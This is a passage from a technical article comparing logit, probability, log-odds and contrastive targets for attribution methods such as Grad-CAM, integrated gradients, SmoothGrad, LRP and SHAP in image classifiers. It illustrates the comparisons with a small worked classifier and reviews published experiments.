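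The middle column shows the effect of the sigmoid head, which has no freedom to shift, without the removal of negative weights. CAM scored worse there than with the softmax head, by 3 points on VGG-16 and almost 8 on ResNet-50. Its improvement therefore depended on discarding negative weights, which Oh and Noh did not try with the softmax head. Only Grad-CAM on VGG-16 gained substantially from the sigmoid head itself.

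The class weights in the loss mattered even more. Oh and Noh normally give the correct class 999 times the weight of each other class. When they used equal weights, the score for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 fell to 9.3 percent. Equal weights, like the usual weights, leave no freedom to shift the logits, so removing that freedom is not enough to produce a good map.

### Separating the shift from everything else

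Neither study isolates the shift as the cause of the improvements. Training with binary cross-entropy changes the differences between class weights as well as their average, and both affect the map. Gairola and colleagues report small differences in accuracy between their probes, so the probes differed by more than a shift.

To separate the two effects, one could take a probe trained with cross-entropy, subtract the average class vector from every class's weights, and redraw the maps. The subtraction leaves every prediction unchanged, so the probe would not need retraining. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) uses the same operation to stabilise language models, because it keeps the mean logit at zero.

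In the three-region classifier, the average weights across classes are 2 for fur, 0.67 for the face and 1 for grass. Subtracting them changes the cat's logit map from (3, 2, 1) to (1, 1.33, 0). The version with a grass weight of 7 gives the same centred map, because centring removes any weight that the classes share equally.

For the DINO backbone, the LRP score would have to rise from 52 percent to near 92 for the shift to account for most of the gain. If it stayed near 52, the benefit would have to come from the different contrasts between classes that the binary cross-entropy probe learned. As a check, one could run the reverse experiment and add the cross-entropy probe's average vector to every class in a centred binary cross-entropy probe. This would leave the probe's ranking of the classes unchanged, but its maps should get worse if the shift is responsible. Testing Oh and Noh's method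 would also require centring the softmax head and then removing its negative weights.

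## Log-probabilities, log-odds and logit differences

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the log-probability, the log-odds, the difference between two logits or the centred logit (the target's logit minus the mean logit). Each is the target's logit minus a quantity computed from the logits, and the shift raises both by the same amount, so it cancels.

The table compares these four scores with the plain logit and the probability. D is the weighted contrast ∇z_c − Σ_{s≠c} a_s ∇z_s, n is the number of classes, and r is a rival class that the user chooses. The saturation column covers only saturation caused by the softmax, since an earlier layer can make any of the six scores stop responding to the input.

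| Score | Formula | Gradient | Shift-invariant? | Saturates when confident? | Cat's map (fur, face, grass) | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | z_c | ∇z_c | No | No | (3, 2, 1) | What raises this class's own score? |
| Probability | p_c | p_c(1 − p_c)D | Yes | Yes | (0.016, 0.218, 0) | What would change the reported probability? |
| Log-probability | z_c − log Σ_k exp(z_k) | (1 − p_c)D | Yes | Yes | (0.018, 0.249, 0) | What would change the loss if this class is correct? |
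| Log-odds | z_c − log Σ_{k≠c} exp(z_k) | D | Yes | No | (0.14, 2.0, 0) | Why this class rather than its likeliest rivals? |
| Logit difference | z_c − z_r | ∇z_c − ∇z_r | Yes | No | (0, 2, 0) with dog as r | Why this class rather than r? |
| Centred logit | z_c − (1/n) Σ_k z_k | ∇z_c − (1/n) Σ_k ∇z_k | Yes | No | (1, 1.33, 0) | Why this class rather than the average class? |

### The same map at three sizes

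At any one image, the gradient maps of the probability, log-probability and log-odds differ only in scale. The last two are increasing functions of p_c, so by the chain rule their gradients are ∇p_c multiplied by a single positive number. For the log-probability this number is 1/p_c, which leaves (1 − p_c)D. For the log-odds it is 1/(p_c(1 − p_c)), which leaves D. Dividing each of the three maps for cat by its largest value gives (0.07, 1, 0).

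In Lerma and Lucas's example, switching from the probability to its logarithm barely changed the Grad-CAM maps and made a clear difference only to RSI-Grad-CAM. The switch multiplies each gradient by 1/p_c. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at one image, so this only rescales the map. RSI-Grad-CAM combines gradients from a series of images, and 1/p_c differs from one image to the next.

Of the three scores, only the log-odds have a gradient that doesn't shrink when the model is confident. In the classifier with weights five times as large, the gradient for the face is 0.00045 for both the probability and the log-probability, but 10 for the log-odds. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026), a paper on tracing language models' outputs to their training data, derives the same advantage and reports that switching from cross-entropy to log-odds raised recall from 1 to 35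 percent in one test.

Log-probability attributions shrink only when the class's probability is near 1, which makes maps for different classes hard to compare. In the original classifier, the face has a value of 0.249 in the cat's log-probability map and −1.75 in the dog's, so it seems to count seven times as strongly against dog as for cat. In the log-odds maps, the values are 2.0 and −1.99, which are almost equal in size.

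The main reason to choose the log-probability is its link to training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (May 2026) examines why some networks' maps change a lot when the image changes slightly. Under simplifying assumptions, it proves that training with a larger learning rate tends to reduce the curvature of the loss with respect to the image, which makes gradient maps more stable. Its maps explain the negative log-probability in order to match this theory. The proof would not carry over directly to logits, because adding the same function of the image to every logit can add any amount of curvature to a logit map without affecting the loss.

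### Log-odds as weight of evidence

Statisticians call a change in log-odds caused by new evidence the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of h after seeing e = log-odds of h before + log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

The last term, the weight of evidence, is positive when e is more probable if h is true than if h is false. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) recommends it for explaining classifiers because it compares a class with its alternatives and separates the evidence from the class's prior probability.

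For the softmax output, Zintgraf and colleagues map the weight of evidence of each patch in base-2 logarithms, so a value of 1 means that the patch doubles the odds.

In the three-region classifier, the odds on cat are about 7 to 1. Setting the face to zero lowers them to 0.95 to 1, a weight of evidence of 2.9. Setting fur to zero lowers them to 3.7 to 1, a weight of 0.9, and removing grass changes nothing. Fur gets almost a third as much credit as the face here, compared with 7 percent in the gradient map, because removing it entirely also makes car much more probable.

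The log-odds can still saturate if software computes them from rounded or adjusted probabilities. A probability that rounds to 1 gives infinite odds. To avoid zero probabilities, Zintgraf and colleagues replaced each p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training images and K the number of classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and roughly 1.2 million training images, this limits the odds to about 1,200 to 1, or 7.1 in natural logarithms. A patch that lowered the true log-odds from 10 to 8 would appear to lower them by only about 0.3. Computing the log-odds directly from the logits, with the formula in the table, avoids both problems.

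Another drawback is that most users know probabilities better than log-odds. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) argues that log-odds are still a natural unit for people. It cites findings that the confidence people express is proportional to log-odds, and that they are less biased when they answer in log-odds than on a linear scale. These findings concern how people judge and report uncertainty, so they do not show that users would read a log-odds heat map correctly. Plain odds may be easier to explain. For example, an attribution of 2 in natural logarithms multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

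Log-odds can also overstate how much a change matters to the user. A fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 and a fall from 0.5 to 0.09 both lower the log-odds by 2.3, but only the second is likely to change the prediction. Someone who wants to know what would change the prediction should look at the probability as well.

### Choosing one rival

The difference between the logits of a target class c and a rival class r equals log(p_c / p_r), because the denominators of the two softmax formulas cancel. No third class affects it, and it suits a user who already has a particular alternative in mind. But someone has to choose the rival, and the map can depend heavily on the choice. The cat's map is (0, 2, 0) with dog as the rival but (3, 2, 0) with car, which makes fur the most important region.

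Some tasks determine which class to compare the target with. Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT by turning one handwritten digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3. They ranked the pixels by the difference between their attribution scores for the two digits, erased up to a fifth of the image, and measured the change in the log-odds between the two digits, which equals the change in their logit difference.

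If no rival class is specified, one can use the class with the highest logit other than the target, which Wang and Wang call max contrast. The two most probable classes then get the same map with opposite signs, since each is the other's strongest rival. Max contrast also ignores every class below the second. In one of Wang and Wang's bird photographs, the network gave probabilities of 0.48 to groove-billed ani, 0.25 to fish crow and 0.18 to shiny cowbird. The bird's head supported both ani and cowbird, but cowbird more strongly. The weighted contrast showed this difference, whereas the max contrast for ani compared ani only with fish crow.

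The log-odds replace the largest rival logit with a smoothed version, log Σ_{k≠c} exp(z_k). In the three-region example this term is 4.05, just above the dog's logit of 4, so the log-odds and max contrast nearly agree. They differ more when several rivals are about equally probable. Max contrast can change abruptly when a small change to the image puts a different rival in second place, whereas the log-odds change gradually.

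In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) drew maps to answer "why P, rather than Q?", where P is the predicted class. They computed the cross-entropy loss as if Q were the correct label, then used its gradient in Grad-CAM. For an image of a spoonbill, the ordinary Grad-CAM map covered much of the bird's body, while the map for "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" highlighted the neck.

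The score they explain is the negative log-probability of Q, so P does not appear in the formula even though the question mentions it. The derivative of this score is p_Q − 1 for Q's logit and p_k for the logit of any other class k. If the network is nearly certain of P, these values are close to −1 for Q, 1 for P and 0 for the rest, so the map is almost the same as the map for z_P − z_Q. In the three-region classifier, the map for "why cat, rather than dog?" is (−0.02, 1.75, 0), close to the exact difference of (0, 2, 0). But if the network gave P a probability of 0.5 and a third class 0.4, evidence for the third class would have almost as much influence as evidence for P.

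Prabhushankar and colleagues also show that the choice of rival often makes little difference to the map. They computed maps for all 999 alternatives to "bull mastiff" for a photograph of a dog and a cat, and most were alike. With a golf ball or a minibus as the rival, the map highlighted the dog's face. With a boxer, a similar breed, the map was more specific and highlighted the snout. When they set Q to bull mastiff itself, the map highlighted the cat, which was keeping the network from being fully confident.

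### Giving every rival the same weight

Centring compares the target with the average class, so no rival class has to be chosen. Shrikumar and colleagues do this in DeepLIFT by subtracting an input's mean contribution over all classes from its contribution to the target's logit. An input that raises all logits equally therefore scores zero, as it does with the centred weights they used in 2016.

Shrikumar and colleagues justify subtracting the mean by the shift invariance of the softmax. This shows that centring is harmless, but gives no reason to choose the mean. Subtracting the contributions for dog from every class would also leave the predictions unchanged, and would give (0, 2, 0) for cat instead of (1, 1.33, 0). Their digit test cannot show whether centring helps, because the mean cancels when they take the difference between two digits' scores.

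The centred logit's map is (n − 1)/n times what Wang and Wang call mean contrast, which subtracts the unweighted average of the rivals' maps from the target's. Both give an implausible rival as much weight as a close one. In the three-region example, car has a probability of only 0.006 but counts as much as dog, so fur gets three quarters of the face's value.

With many classes, mean contrast can be almost indistinguishable from the plain logit. Wang and Wang found this for Grad-CAM on photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Eriksson and colleagues confirmed it. They also changed ImageNet photographs slightly in the direction of each score's gradient. Following the logit or mean contrast raised the target's logit, while following the max or weighted contrast raised its probability and the network's accuracy.

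Both groups attribute the resemblance at least partly to dividing the rivals' maps by 199. But if all 199 rivals had the same map, summing the maps and dividing by 199 would return that map at full strength. Wang and Wang's other explanation, that positive and negative values cancel, is more convincing. It also fits Eriksson and colleagues' use of ordinary gradient descent to train their network, which tends to keep the average class vector small. Centring could make a much larger difference after training with Adam.

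### Two contrastive forms of LRP

Contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), by Gu and colleagues, first passes the target's logit back to the pixels, as in standard LRP. It then makes a second map by dividing the same amount equally among all the other classes and passing it back, subtracts this map from the first, and sets negative values to zero. In photographs showing both zebras and elephants, it highlighted only the target animal.

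Gu and colleagues also covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch at each map's highest point and measured how far the correct class's activation fell. On AlexNet, the average fall was 0.162 with LRP and 0.209 with the contrastive version. On VGG-16 the two were closer, at 0.371 and 0.384. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method, caused a larger fall on VGG-16, 0.448, even though its maps depend little on the class, so the test is a poor measure of how well a map separates classes.

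Gu and colleagues acknowledge that similar classes still get similar maps. This is probably because their method weights rivals equally, so each of 999 rivals gets only about 0.1 percent of the total penalty. Softmax-gradient LRP, by Iwana and colleagues, instead gives each rival a penalty proportional to its probability. They tested whether the method could find evidence for the second most probable class by covering a small patch at the highest point of that class's map. At all five patch sizes, covering their method's patch lowered the class's probability more than covering the other methods' patches. With ordinary LRP the probability rose, which suggests that the highest point was on the main object.

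Neither method gives the same result as explaining the log-odds. The three-region classifier shows the difference, before negative values are set to zero:

| | Fur | Face | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the log-odds | 0.14 | 2 | 0 |
| Contrastive LRP | 0.75 | 2 | −2.75 |
| Softmax-gradient LRP | −0.023 | 0.036 | −0.013 |

Grass adds 1 to every logit, so it should get zero. But LRP divides each class's starting amount among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. Contrastive LRP starts with 6 for cat and −3 each for dog and car, and grass receives car's entire −3 because it is the only evidence for car. Setting negative values to zero hides this error but doesn't fix its cause. If we raise the grass weight from 1 to 7 for all classes, the value for fur changes from 0.75 to 1.2 while the face stays at 2, so contrastive LRP is not shift-invariant.

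Wang and Wang object that Iwana and colleagues do not sufficiently justify using the softmax derivatives as starting values. The example supports the objection. LRP is designed to distribute an amount, such as a logit, whereas a derivative is a rate of change. Multiplying each derivative by its class's logit before passing it back gives (0.016, 0.218, 0), which is exactly the gradient map for the cat's probability.

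## How the choice works out in different attribution methods

Plain gradients and gradient times input follow the gradient identity exactly, so changing their target from the logit to the probability contrasts the class with its rivals and multiplies the result by p_c(1 − p_c). In other methods, the effect of the target also depends on further steps, such as discarding negative values or averaging over altered images.

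### Grad-CAM and its final ReLU

Selvaraju and colleagues define Grad-CAM with the score before the softmax. Until its final ReLU, the method is linear in that score, because it only averages gradients over each feature map and adds up the weighted maps. Wang and Wang show that if the target is the probability instead, Grad-CAM without the ReLU therefore becomes the weighted contrast multiplied by p_c(1 − p_c). Eriksson and colleagues extend the proof to XGradCAM, a variant that gives more weight to gradients where the feature map is more active.

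Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to Grad-CAM because negative regions probably belong to other classes. Without it, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object. With a logit target, the ReLU removes regions that lower the class's own score. With a probability target, it removes regions that favor other classes over the target class, even if those regions also raise the target's logit.

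Suppose that each region of the three-region classifier is one cell of an image with its own feature map. Up to a constant factor, Grad-CAM then gives these maps for dog, the runner-up:

| Target for dog | Before the ReLU (fur, face, grass) | After the ReLU | Stretched to the colour range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | (3, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0.33) |
| Probability | (0.002, −0.208, 0) | (0.002, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

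The face counts against "dog" about 100 times as strongly as fur counts for it. But after the ReLU and the stretching, the probability map shows only fur, at full brightness. It is better to keep the negative values when explaining a probability with Grad-CAM, and to draw them in a second colour, as Eriksson and colleagues did.

The ReLU can hide much of the map even when the target is the logit. In all the bird photographs that Eriksson and colleagues show, the logit map without the ReLU had larger negative areas than positive ones. Wang and Wang had reported the opposite, possibly because they drew their maps differently.

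The conversion to probabilities works less well for FullGrad, which combines gradients from many layers and normally takes absolute values. Eriksson and colleagues stopped taking absolute values to make the method linear, but the maps were then entirely negative. They had to normalise them to bring out the contrast between classes, so the signs in the final maps no longer show which regions support the class.

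The algebra still holds in vision transformers, but Grad-CAM relies on the assumption that each output of a late attention block describes the image patch in the same position. Attention can mix information from distant patches, so this assumption may fail whether the target is a logit or a softmax probability.

### The exponential in Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM gives a small weight to a feature map that is active in only a few places. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three feature maps of 80 cells each, active in 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 in every active cell and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller patterns almost disappear. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted sum of the positive ones, which is intended to keep small patterns from being underweighted.

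The formula for these weights contains second and third derivatives of the score. A network built from linear layers and ReLUs has logits whose second and third derivatives are zero almost everywhere, which would leave the formula undefined. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore use exp(z_c) as the score. Write g for the logit's gradient at one position and ΣA for the sum of the feature map's values. The weight for that position is then

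g² / (2g² + g³ ΣA) = 1 / (2 + g ΣA)

Grad-CAM++ differentiates exp(z_c), the exponential of the logit, but in practice it explains the logit itself. The exponential appears in every derivative in the formula for the method's weights, so it cancels there. It remains only as a factor in the gradient that the weights multiply. Lerma and Lucas (2022) point out in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* that this factor is the same across the whole map and disappears when software rescales the colours. Although exp(z_c) is the numerator of the softmax, it contains no information about the other classes without the denominator.

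Lerma and Lucas also question the derivation, because using exp(λz_c) with any positive λ would be just as legitimate but give different weights. In practice, most of the weights hardly vary. For one image in a VGG-16 network, they mostly lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and across 10,000 images they again clustered around one half. A few were unstable, and the largest exceeded a million in magnitude. Apart from these outliers, Grad-CAM++ is nearly the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero before averaging.

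Removing negative gradients this early is not a linear step, so explaining the probability no longer gives exactly the weighted contrast, even without the final ReLU. Explaining the logit can produce a blank map, as in the earlier example where every weight falls by 4 and all the cat's logit gradients are negative.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also derive weights for the probability but choose the exponential for its simplicity. They say the softmax version needs only a single backward pass, but its second and third derivatives contain the gradient of each class's logit, and ordinary backpropagation computes these one class at a time.

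### Integrated gradients

In their image experiments, Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to explain the probability. The three-region classifier illustrates the effect of this choice. On the straight path from an all-zero baseline, all three inputs equal α, which rises from 0 to 1, so the logits are 6α for cat, 4α for dog and α for car.

The gradient of the cat's logit is (3, 2, 1) everywhere on the path, so the attributions are also (3, 2, 1). The gradient of the cat's probability changes along the path, with components 3 p_cat p_car for fur, 2 p_cat(1 − p_cat) for the face and 0 for grass. Numerical integration gives attributions of about (0.14, 0.40, 0). For the log-odds, the gradient is always 2 for the face and 3 / (1 + exp(3α)) for fur, which integrates to 3 + ln 2 − ln(1 + e³), or about 0.64.

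| Target for cat | Gradient at the image (fur, face, grass) | Integrated gradients | Total | Integrated gradients, weights × 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) | 6 | (15, 10, 5) | 30 |
| Probability | (0.016, 0.218, 0) | (0.14, 0.40, 0) | 0.54 | (0.15, 0.52, 0) | 0.67 |
| Log-odds | (0.14, 2, 0) | (0.64, 2, 0) | 2.64 | (0.69, 10, 0) | 10.69 |

Fur gets 36 percent as much credit as the face here, compared with 7 percent in the gradient map for the probability. Near the baseline, car is almost as probable as dog, and fur helps rule out car. By the end of the path, dog is the only serious alternative to cat, and fur doesn't help distinguish the two.

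The last two columns show why saturation at the final image harms integrated gradients less. Multiplying the weights by 5 shrinks the face's probability gradient at the image about 480-fold, but the face's integrated attribution rises from 0.40 to 0.52. With these weights, 90 percent of the rise in the cat's probability happens in the first 27 percent of the path, so most of the attribution comes from that stretch.

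The same happens in a real network. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the gradients for the reflex camera photograph mostly missed the camera at full brightness. They also computed gradients for darker versions of the photograph. At low brightness, the gradients were much larger and the most important pixels were on the camera. The area above the camera gained importance only as the image brightened and the gradients shrank to almost nothing, so an average over the path mostly reflects the camera.

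*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reverses the usual saturation argument, preferring the probability because saturated logits can have tiny or unstable gradients. Switching to logits lowered the method's main evaluation score in every setting, although that score tracks the model's confidence. The paper's explanation fits the noisy gradients that Miglani and colleagues found where logits level off.

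Wang and Wang include integrated gradients among the methods for which explaining the probability is equivalent to the weighted contrast. Their argument uses networks with ReLUs and no biases, where doubling the brightness of an image doubles every logit. Integrated gradients of these logits from a zero baseline therefore equal gradient times input. But doubling the logits does not double the probabilities, so this equality does not extend to the probabilities. In the three-region classifier, the weighted contrast of the three integrated-gradients maps is (0.14, 2, 0), which gives fur 7 percent of the face's value, compared with 36 percent when the probability is integrated directly. The results differ because the contrast uses the rivals' shares at the final image, while integrating the probability uses their shares at each point along the path.

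### Must integrated gradients explain the probability?

The mathematics of integrated gradients does not require probabilities. Sundararajan and colleagues state their completeness theorem for any real-valued function that is differentiable almost everywhere, which includes the logit. Lerma and Lucas nevertheless claim that the method cannot use logits "without losing the property of being model-agnostic".

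The claim could instead be about access to the model. If a classifier returns only probabilities, a user cannot compute its logits without looking inside it. But integrated gradients already needs the model's gradients, which a complete black box would not provide. Other classifiers return logits, and for them the same reasoning would favour the logit.

A stronger reading is that any two models with the same predictions should get the same explanation. This rules out the raw logit, as the shifted grass weights showed. It allows the probability, but also the other shift-invariant scores, such as the log-odds, because they can be calculated from the probabilities alone.

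Later papers do not always follow the original choice. *GAUGE*, for example, cites integrated gradients as a method that works before the softmax.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed SmoothGrad because a pixel's gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical to people. The method adds different random noise to each of many copies of an image and averages their gradient maps. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The formula accepts any class score, and they used logits when comparing the maps for two classes.

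If the target is the probability, the less confident copies can dominate the average, as less confident photographs do when maps are averaged across photographs. For example, if three copies differ only in their face values of 0.8, 1 and 1.2, the classifier with weights multiplied by 5 gives log-odds of cat of about 8, 10 and 12. The copy with a face value of 0.8 then supplies 87 percent of the average gradient for the face.

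Random sampling makes this worse. If the noise in the face value has a standard deviation of 0.2, about half of the long-run average comes from copies with a face value below 0.6. Only one copy in 44 has a value that low, and nearly a third of runs with 50 copies would contain none. The size of the result therefore depends heavily on a few random draws. In a real network the pattern of the gradient also varies between copies, so a few copies could determine what the map looks like, which averaging is meant to prevent.

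Less confident copies are closer to a change in the prediction, which could be a reason to give them more weight. Integrated gradients use a similar weighting, but their path is fixed and their attributions must add up to a known total. SmoothGrad has no such total, and the number of uncertain copies it includes depends on chance. Averaging the gradients of the log-odds keeps the contrast between classes without giving uncertain copies extra weight.

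Smilkov and colleagues compared two classes by scaling each logit map to values between 0 and 1 and subtracting one from the other. The result can differ from an explanation of the difference between the logits. If the scaling sends the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1, the cat's map of (3, 2, 1) becomes (1, 0.5, 0) and the dog's map of (3, 0, 1) becomes (1, 0, 0.33). Their difference is (0, 0.5, −0.33), so grass seems to favour dog although it adds 1 to both logits. Subtracting the unscaled maps gives the correct pattern, (0, 2, 0).

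### Occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP

Like occlusion, several methods use no gradients and only record how the output changes when parts of the image are missing. RISE covers random parts of the image many times and gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which it was visible. LIME fits a linear model that predicts the score from which regions are visible. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score when the region is added, taken over every order in which the regions could be added. Wang and Wang note that most methods of this kind explain the probability.

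The three-region classifier has only eight combinations of visible and hidden regions, so we can calculate all four results exactly. We set hidden regions to 0 and give every combination the same weight in RISE and LIME.

| Method | Logit | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (3, 2, 1) | (0.09, 0.39, 0) | (0.64, 2, 0) |
| RISE | (4.5, 4, 3.5) | (0.68, 0.83, 0.62) | (0.95, 1.63, 0.63) |
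| LIME | (3, 2, 1) | (0.12, 0.42, 0) | (0.64, 2, 0) |
| SHAP | (3, 2, 1) | (0.12, 0.42, 0) | (0.64, 2, 0) |

RISE reports average scores rather than changes in score. A region with no effect, such as a patch of grass, still gets the overall average, so only the differences between regions matter.

In this classifier, the logit and the log-odds are both sums of separate terms for each region, so occlusion, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients agree for these two scores. For instance, the log-odds of cat are 2 × face + 3 × fur − ln(1 + exp(3 × fur)), so removing fur has the same effect whether or not the face is visible. The probability is not such a sum, so the result depends on which combinations of regions a method tries. Deeper networks add further interactions between regions, which can affect any of the three scores.

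Redundant evidence is a bigger problem for the probability. In the classifier with weights multiplied by 5, if the face is divided into two halves that each add 5 to the cat's logit, covering either half lowers the cat's probability by only 0.007, but covering both lowers it by 0.50. The log-odds fall by 5 when one half is covered and by 10 when both are.

Sundararajan and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of removing features one by one. The changes can be too small when either of two features would be enough, and too large when the network needs both. SHAP does better because it also tests each half while the other is missing. If fur and grass stay visible, SHAP gives each half 0.25 of the probability. Larger covering squares help occlusion for the same reason, but they make the map coarser.

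The SHAP software can also work on a log-odds scale, through the "link" setting of its general-purpose explainer, KernelExplainer. With "identity", the attributions add up to a change in the model's output. With "logit", the software first converts each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), and the attributions add up to a change in log-odds. "Logit" here means the statistical logit, not the network's own logit z_c. The conversion only makes sense if the model returns probabilities, and rounding to 1 can again produce infinite values.

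### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

LRP and DeepLIFT pass credit back one layer at a time, so they need a rule for every kind of layer. The last linear layer is easy because a logit is a sum, and each feature's contribution is its value times its weight. The softmax probability of cat can't be split this way because it is not a sum of contributions from the cat, dog and car logits. The dog and car logits affect it only through the denominator. Both methods therefore usually start from the logit, which also avoids the saturation that concerned Shrikumar and colleagues.

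Starting LRP from the probability instead of the logit only rescales the map. If LRP starts with 0.876 at the cat output instead of 6 and passes it back through the same weights, the map changes from (3, 2, 1) to about (0.44, 0.29, 0.15). The map still contains no contrast with dog or car, so it does not explain the probability.

For a classifier with a single sigmoid output, DeepLIFT has a natural rule for attributing the probability. It multiplies each contribution to the logit by the total change in the probability divided by the total change in the logit. This factor is the same for every contribution, so the choice of target affects only the scale of the map.

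One can add a contrast to LRP by building it into the last layer before running LRP. Subtracting the weighted average of the rivals' weights from the cat's weights gives a new output with weights of about (0.14, 2, 0) and a value of 2.14. LRP's normal rule then distributes that value as (0.14, 2, 0), correctly giving grass nothing.

Even with a shift-invariant target, LRP and DeepLIFT can give different maps for equivalent networks. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks:

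f = ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

The two networks, f and g, always give the same output, which is 1 when x_1 = 3 and x_2 = 1. From a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to x_1 and −0.5 to x_2 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same answer for f but attributes 2 and −1 in g, because it divides the credit at each intermediate step and the two networks take different steps. Requiring equivalent models to have identical maps is therefore a reason to avoid methods like DeepLIFT altogether, but a weak reason to choose one target over another when using them.

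### What software explains by default

Most attribution software explains whatever number the model returns for the chosen class, so the target depends on whether the model ends with a softmax. Wang and Wang point out that PyTorch classifiers usually output logits. People who use integrated gradients through Captum or TorchRay, two attribution libraries for PyTorch, therefore often explain the logit, even though the original method used the probability. The code for *Spectral Integrated Gradients* explains the probability by applying a softmax to the model's output before it selects the class and computes the gradient.

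The opposite mismatch occurs with Grad-CAM. The original method used logits, but Lerma and Lucas found implementations that use probabilities. They suggest that probabilities are easier to use when a third party supplies the model and the logits are hard to reach. The ready-made image classifiers in Keras, another deep learning library, return probabilities unless the user switches off the final softmax.

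Other libraries' examples compute maps for logits. iNNvestigate, which works with Keras models, has a function that removes the softmax, and its examples call this function before computing a map. The tutorials for Xplique, written mainly for TensorFlow, likewise replace the final softmax with a linear output. Defaults and examples can change between versions, so it is safer to test whether the model outputs logits or probabilities than to infer this from the library.

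The quickest way to tell whether a model outputs logits or probabilities is to run one image through it and add up the outputs. Probabilities are never negative and add up to 1, while logits normally fail at least one of these conditions. For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the attributions add up to the change in the score between the baseline and the image. If they add up to more than 1, the target cannot be a probability.

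If the model returns logits, a short wrapper can compute any other target from them. For gradient-based methods and methods that cover parts of the image, the wrapper can return the log-odds, computed directly from the logits to avoid rounding errors. With LRP and DeepLIFT, a wrapper adds operations for which the library may have no suitable rule. Changing the last layer's weights instead, as in the contrast above, avoids that problem.

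## What the comparative experiments found

The gradient identity shows how logit and probability maps differ, but not which better identifies the pixels a real network relies on. Researchers have tried to measure this, usually by changing the pixels a map ranks highly and recording how the network's output responds. They also have to choose whether to record the logit or the probability.

### Tests also need a score

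In a deletion test, researchers remove pixels from an image in order of importance and record how quickly the class's score falls. In an insertion test, they add the pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred image and record how quickly the score rises.

In the three-region classifier, the logit map for cat ranks the fur first, while the probability map ranks the face first. Deleting the fur lowers the cat logit by 3 and the cat probability by 0.09. Deleting the face lowers them by 2 and 0.39. Each map therefore does better when the deletion test records the score that map targets.

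Srinivas and Fleuret advise researchers to record the change in probability or accuracy. If we read the logits as a density over images, a fall in the cat's logit means only that the altered image is less typical of cat photographs, which need not affect the prediction. In the classifier with a grass weight of 7, a test that records the logit would give a better score to a map that ranks grass first, although grass has no effect on the probabilities.

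This is good advice for anyone who wants to explain predictions, but it gives probability maps a built-in advantage in the comparison. Eriksson and colleagues make this point about Wang and Wang's experiments, which they reproduced. All the results use the class probability as the measure of success, so Eriksson and colleagues thought maps made from the probability would obviously do better, and they call the results "very expected".

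The advantage does not guarantee a better result, because a deletion test removes whole regions while a gradient describes the effect of small changes. In Williamson and colleagues' masking test on VGG-19, the contrastive maps did worse even though the test recorded the probability.

### Moving pixels in the direction of the map

Wang and Wang ran their first experiment on nine convolutional networks and ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They made each pixel slightly brighter or darker according to the sign of its value in the map for the correct class, in one, two or ten steps. Changes based on the logit map mainly raised the logit, while changes based on the weighted contrast, which equals the probability map up to scale, raised the probability and the accuracy.

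For a single small step, calculus already predicts this outcome. If each input may change by at most ε, the score S can rise by at most about

ε Σ_i |∂S/∂x_i|

and moving every input in the direction of the gradient's sign achieves this maximum. No other map can then raise the probability more than the probability's own gradient map, and the same is true of the logit.

The difference can be large for a class the network has not predicted. Suppose we try to promote "dog" in the three-region classifier by changing each input by at most 0.01. The dog's logit map is (3, 0, 1), so following it raises fur and grass. This adds 0.04 to the dog's logit but only about 0.00002 to its probability, because the cat's logit rises by the same amount. Following the probability map raises fur and lowers the face, which adds 0.03 to the logit and 0.002 to the probability. That is about 100 times the probability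 gain from following the logit map.

The experiment therefore mainly confirms the algebra. It also shows that accuracy rises and falls with the softmax probability, as expected, because raising the correct class's logit does not correct a wrong prediction if the other classes' logits rise equally. The procedure uses only the sign of each pixel's value, so it cannot show whether a map assigns its highest values to the right pixels.

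Eriksson and colleagues found the same pattern with newer versions of the networks, after correcting two errors in the published description. The paper stated a limit of 0.001 on each pixel's change, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the original researchers told Eriksson's team that they had used 0.003. The formula for enforcing the limit also had its minimum and maximum swapped, so the printed version would never have restricted anything. Even the larger limit is smaller than the step between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which has 256 levels.

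### Keeping only part of a bird

The second experiment makes much larger changes. Wang and Wang took a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 200 kinds of bird and drew Grad-CAM maps without the final ReLU. They kept the pixels with positive values for a class and blurred the rest, which should help that class against its main rival. Then they kept only the negative pixels, which should hurt it. For the top class they measured the relative probability

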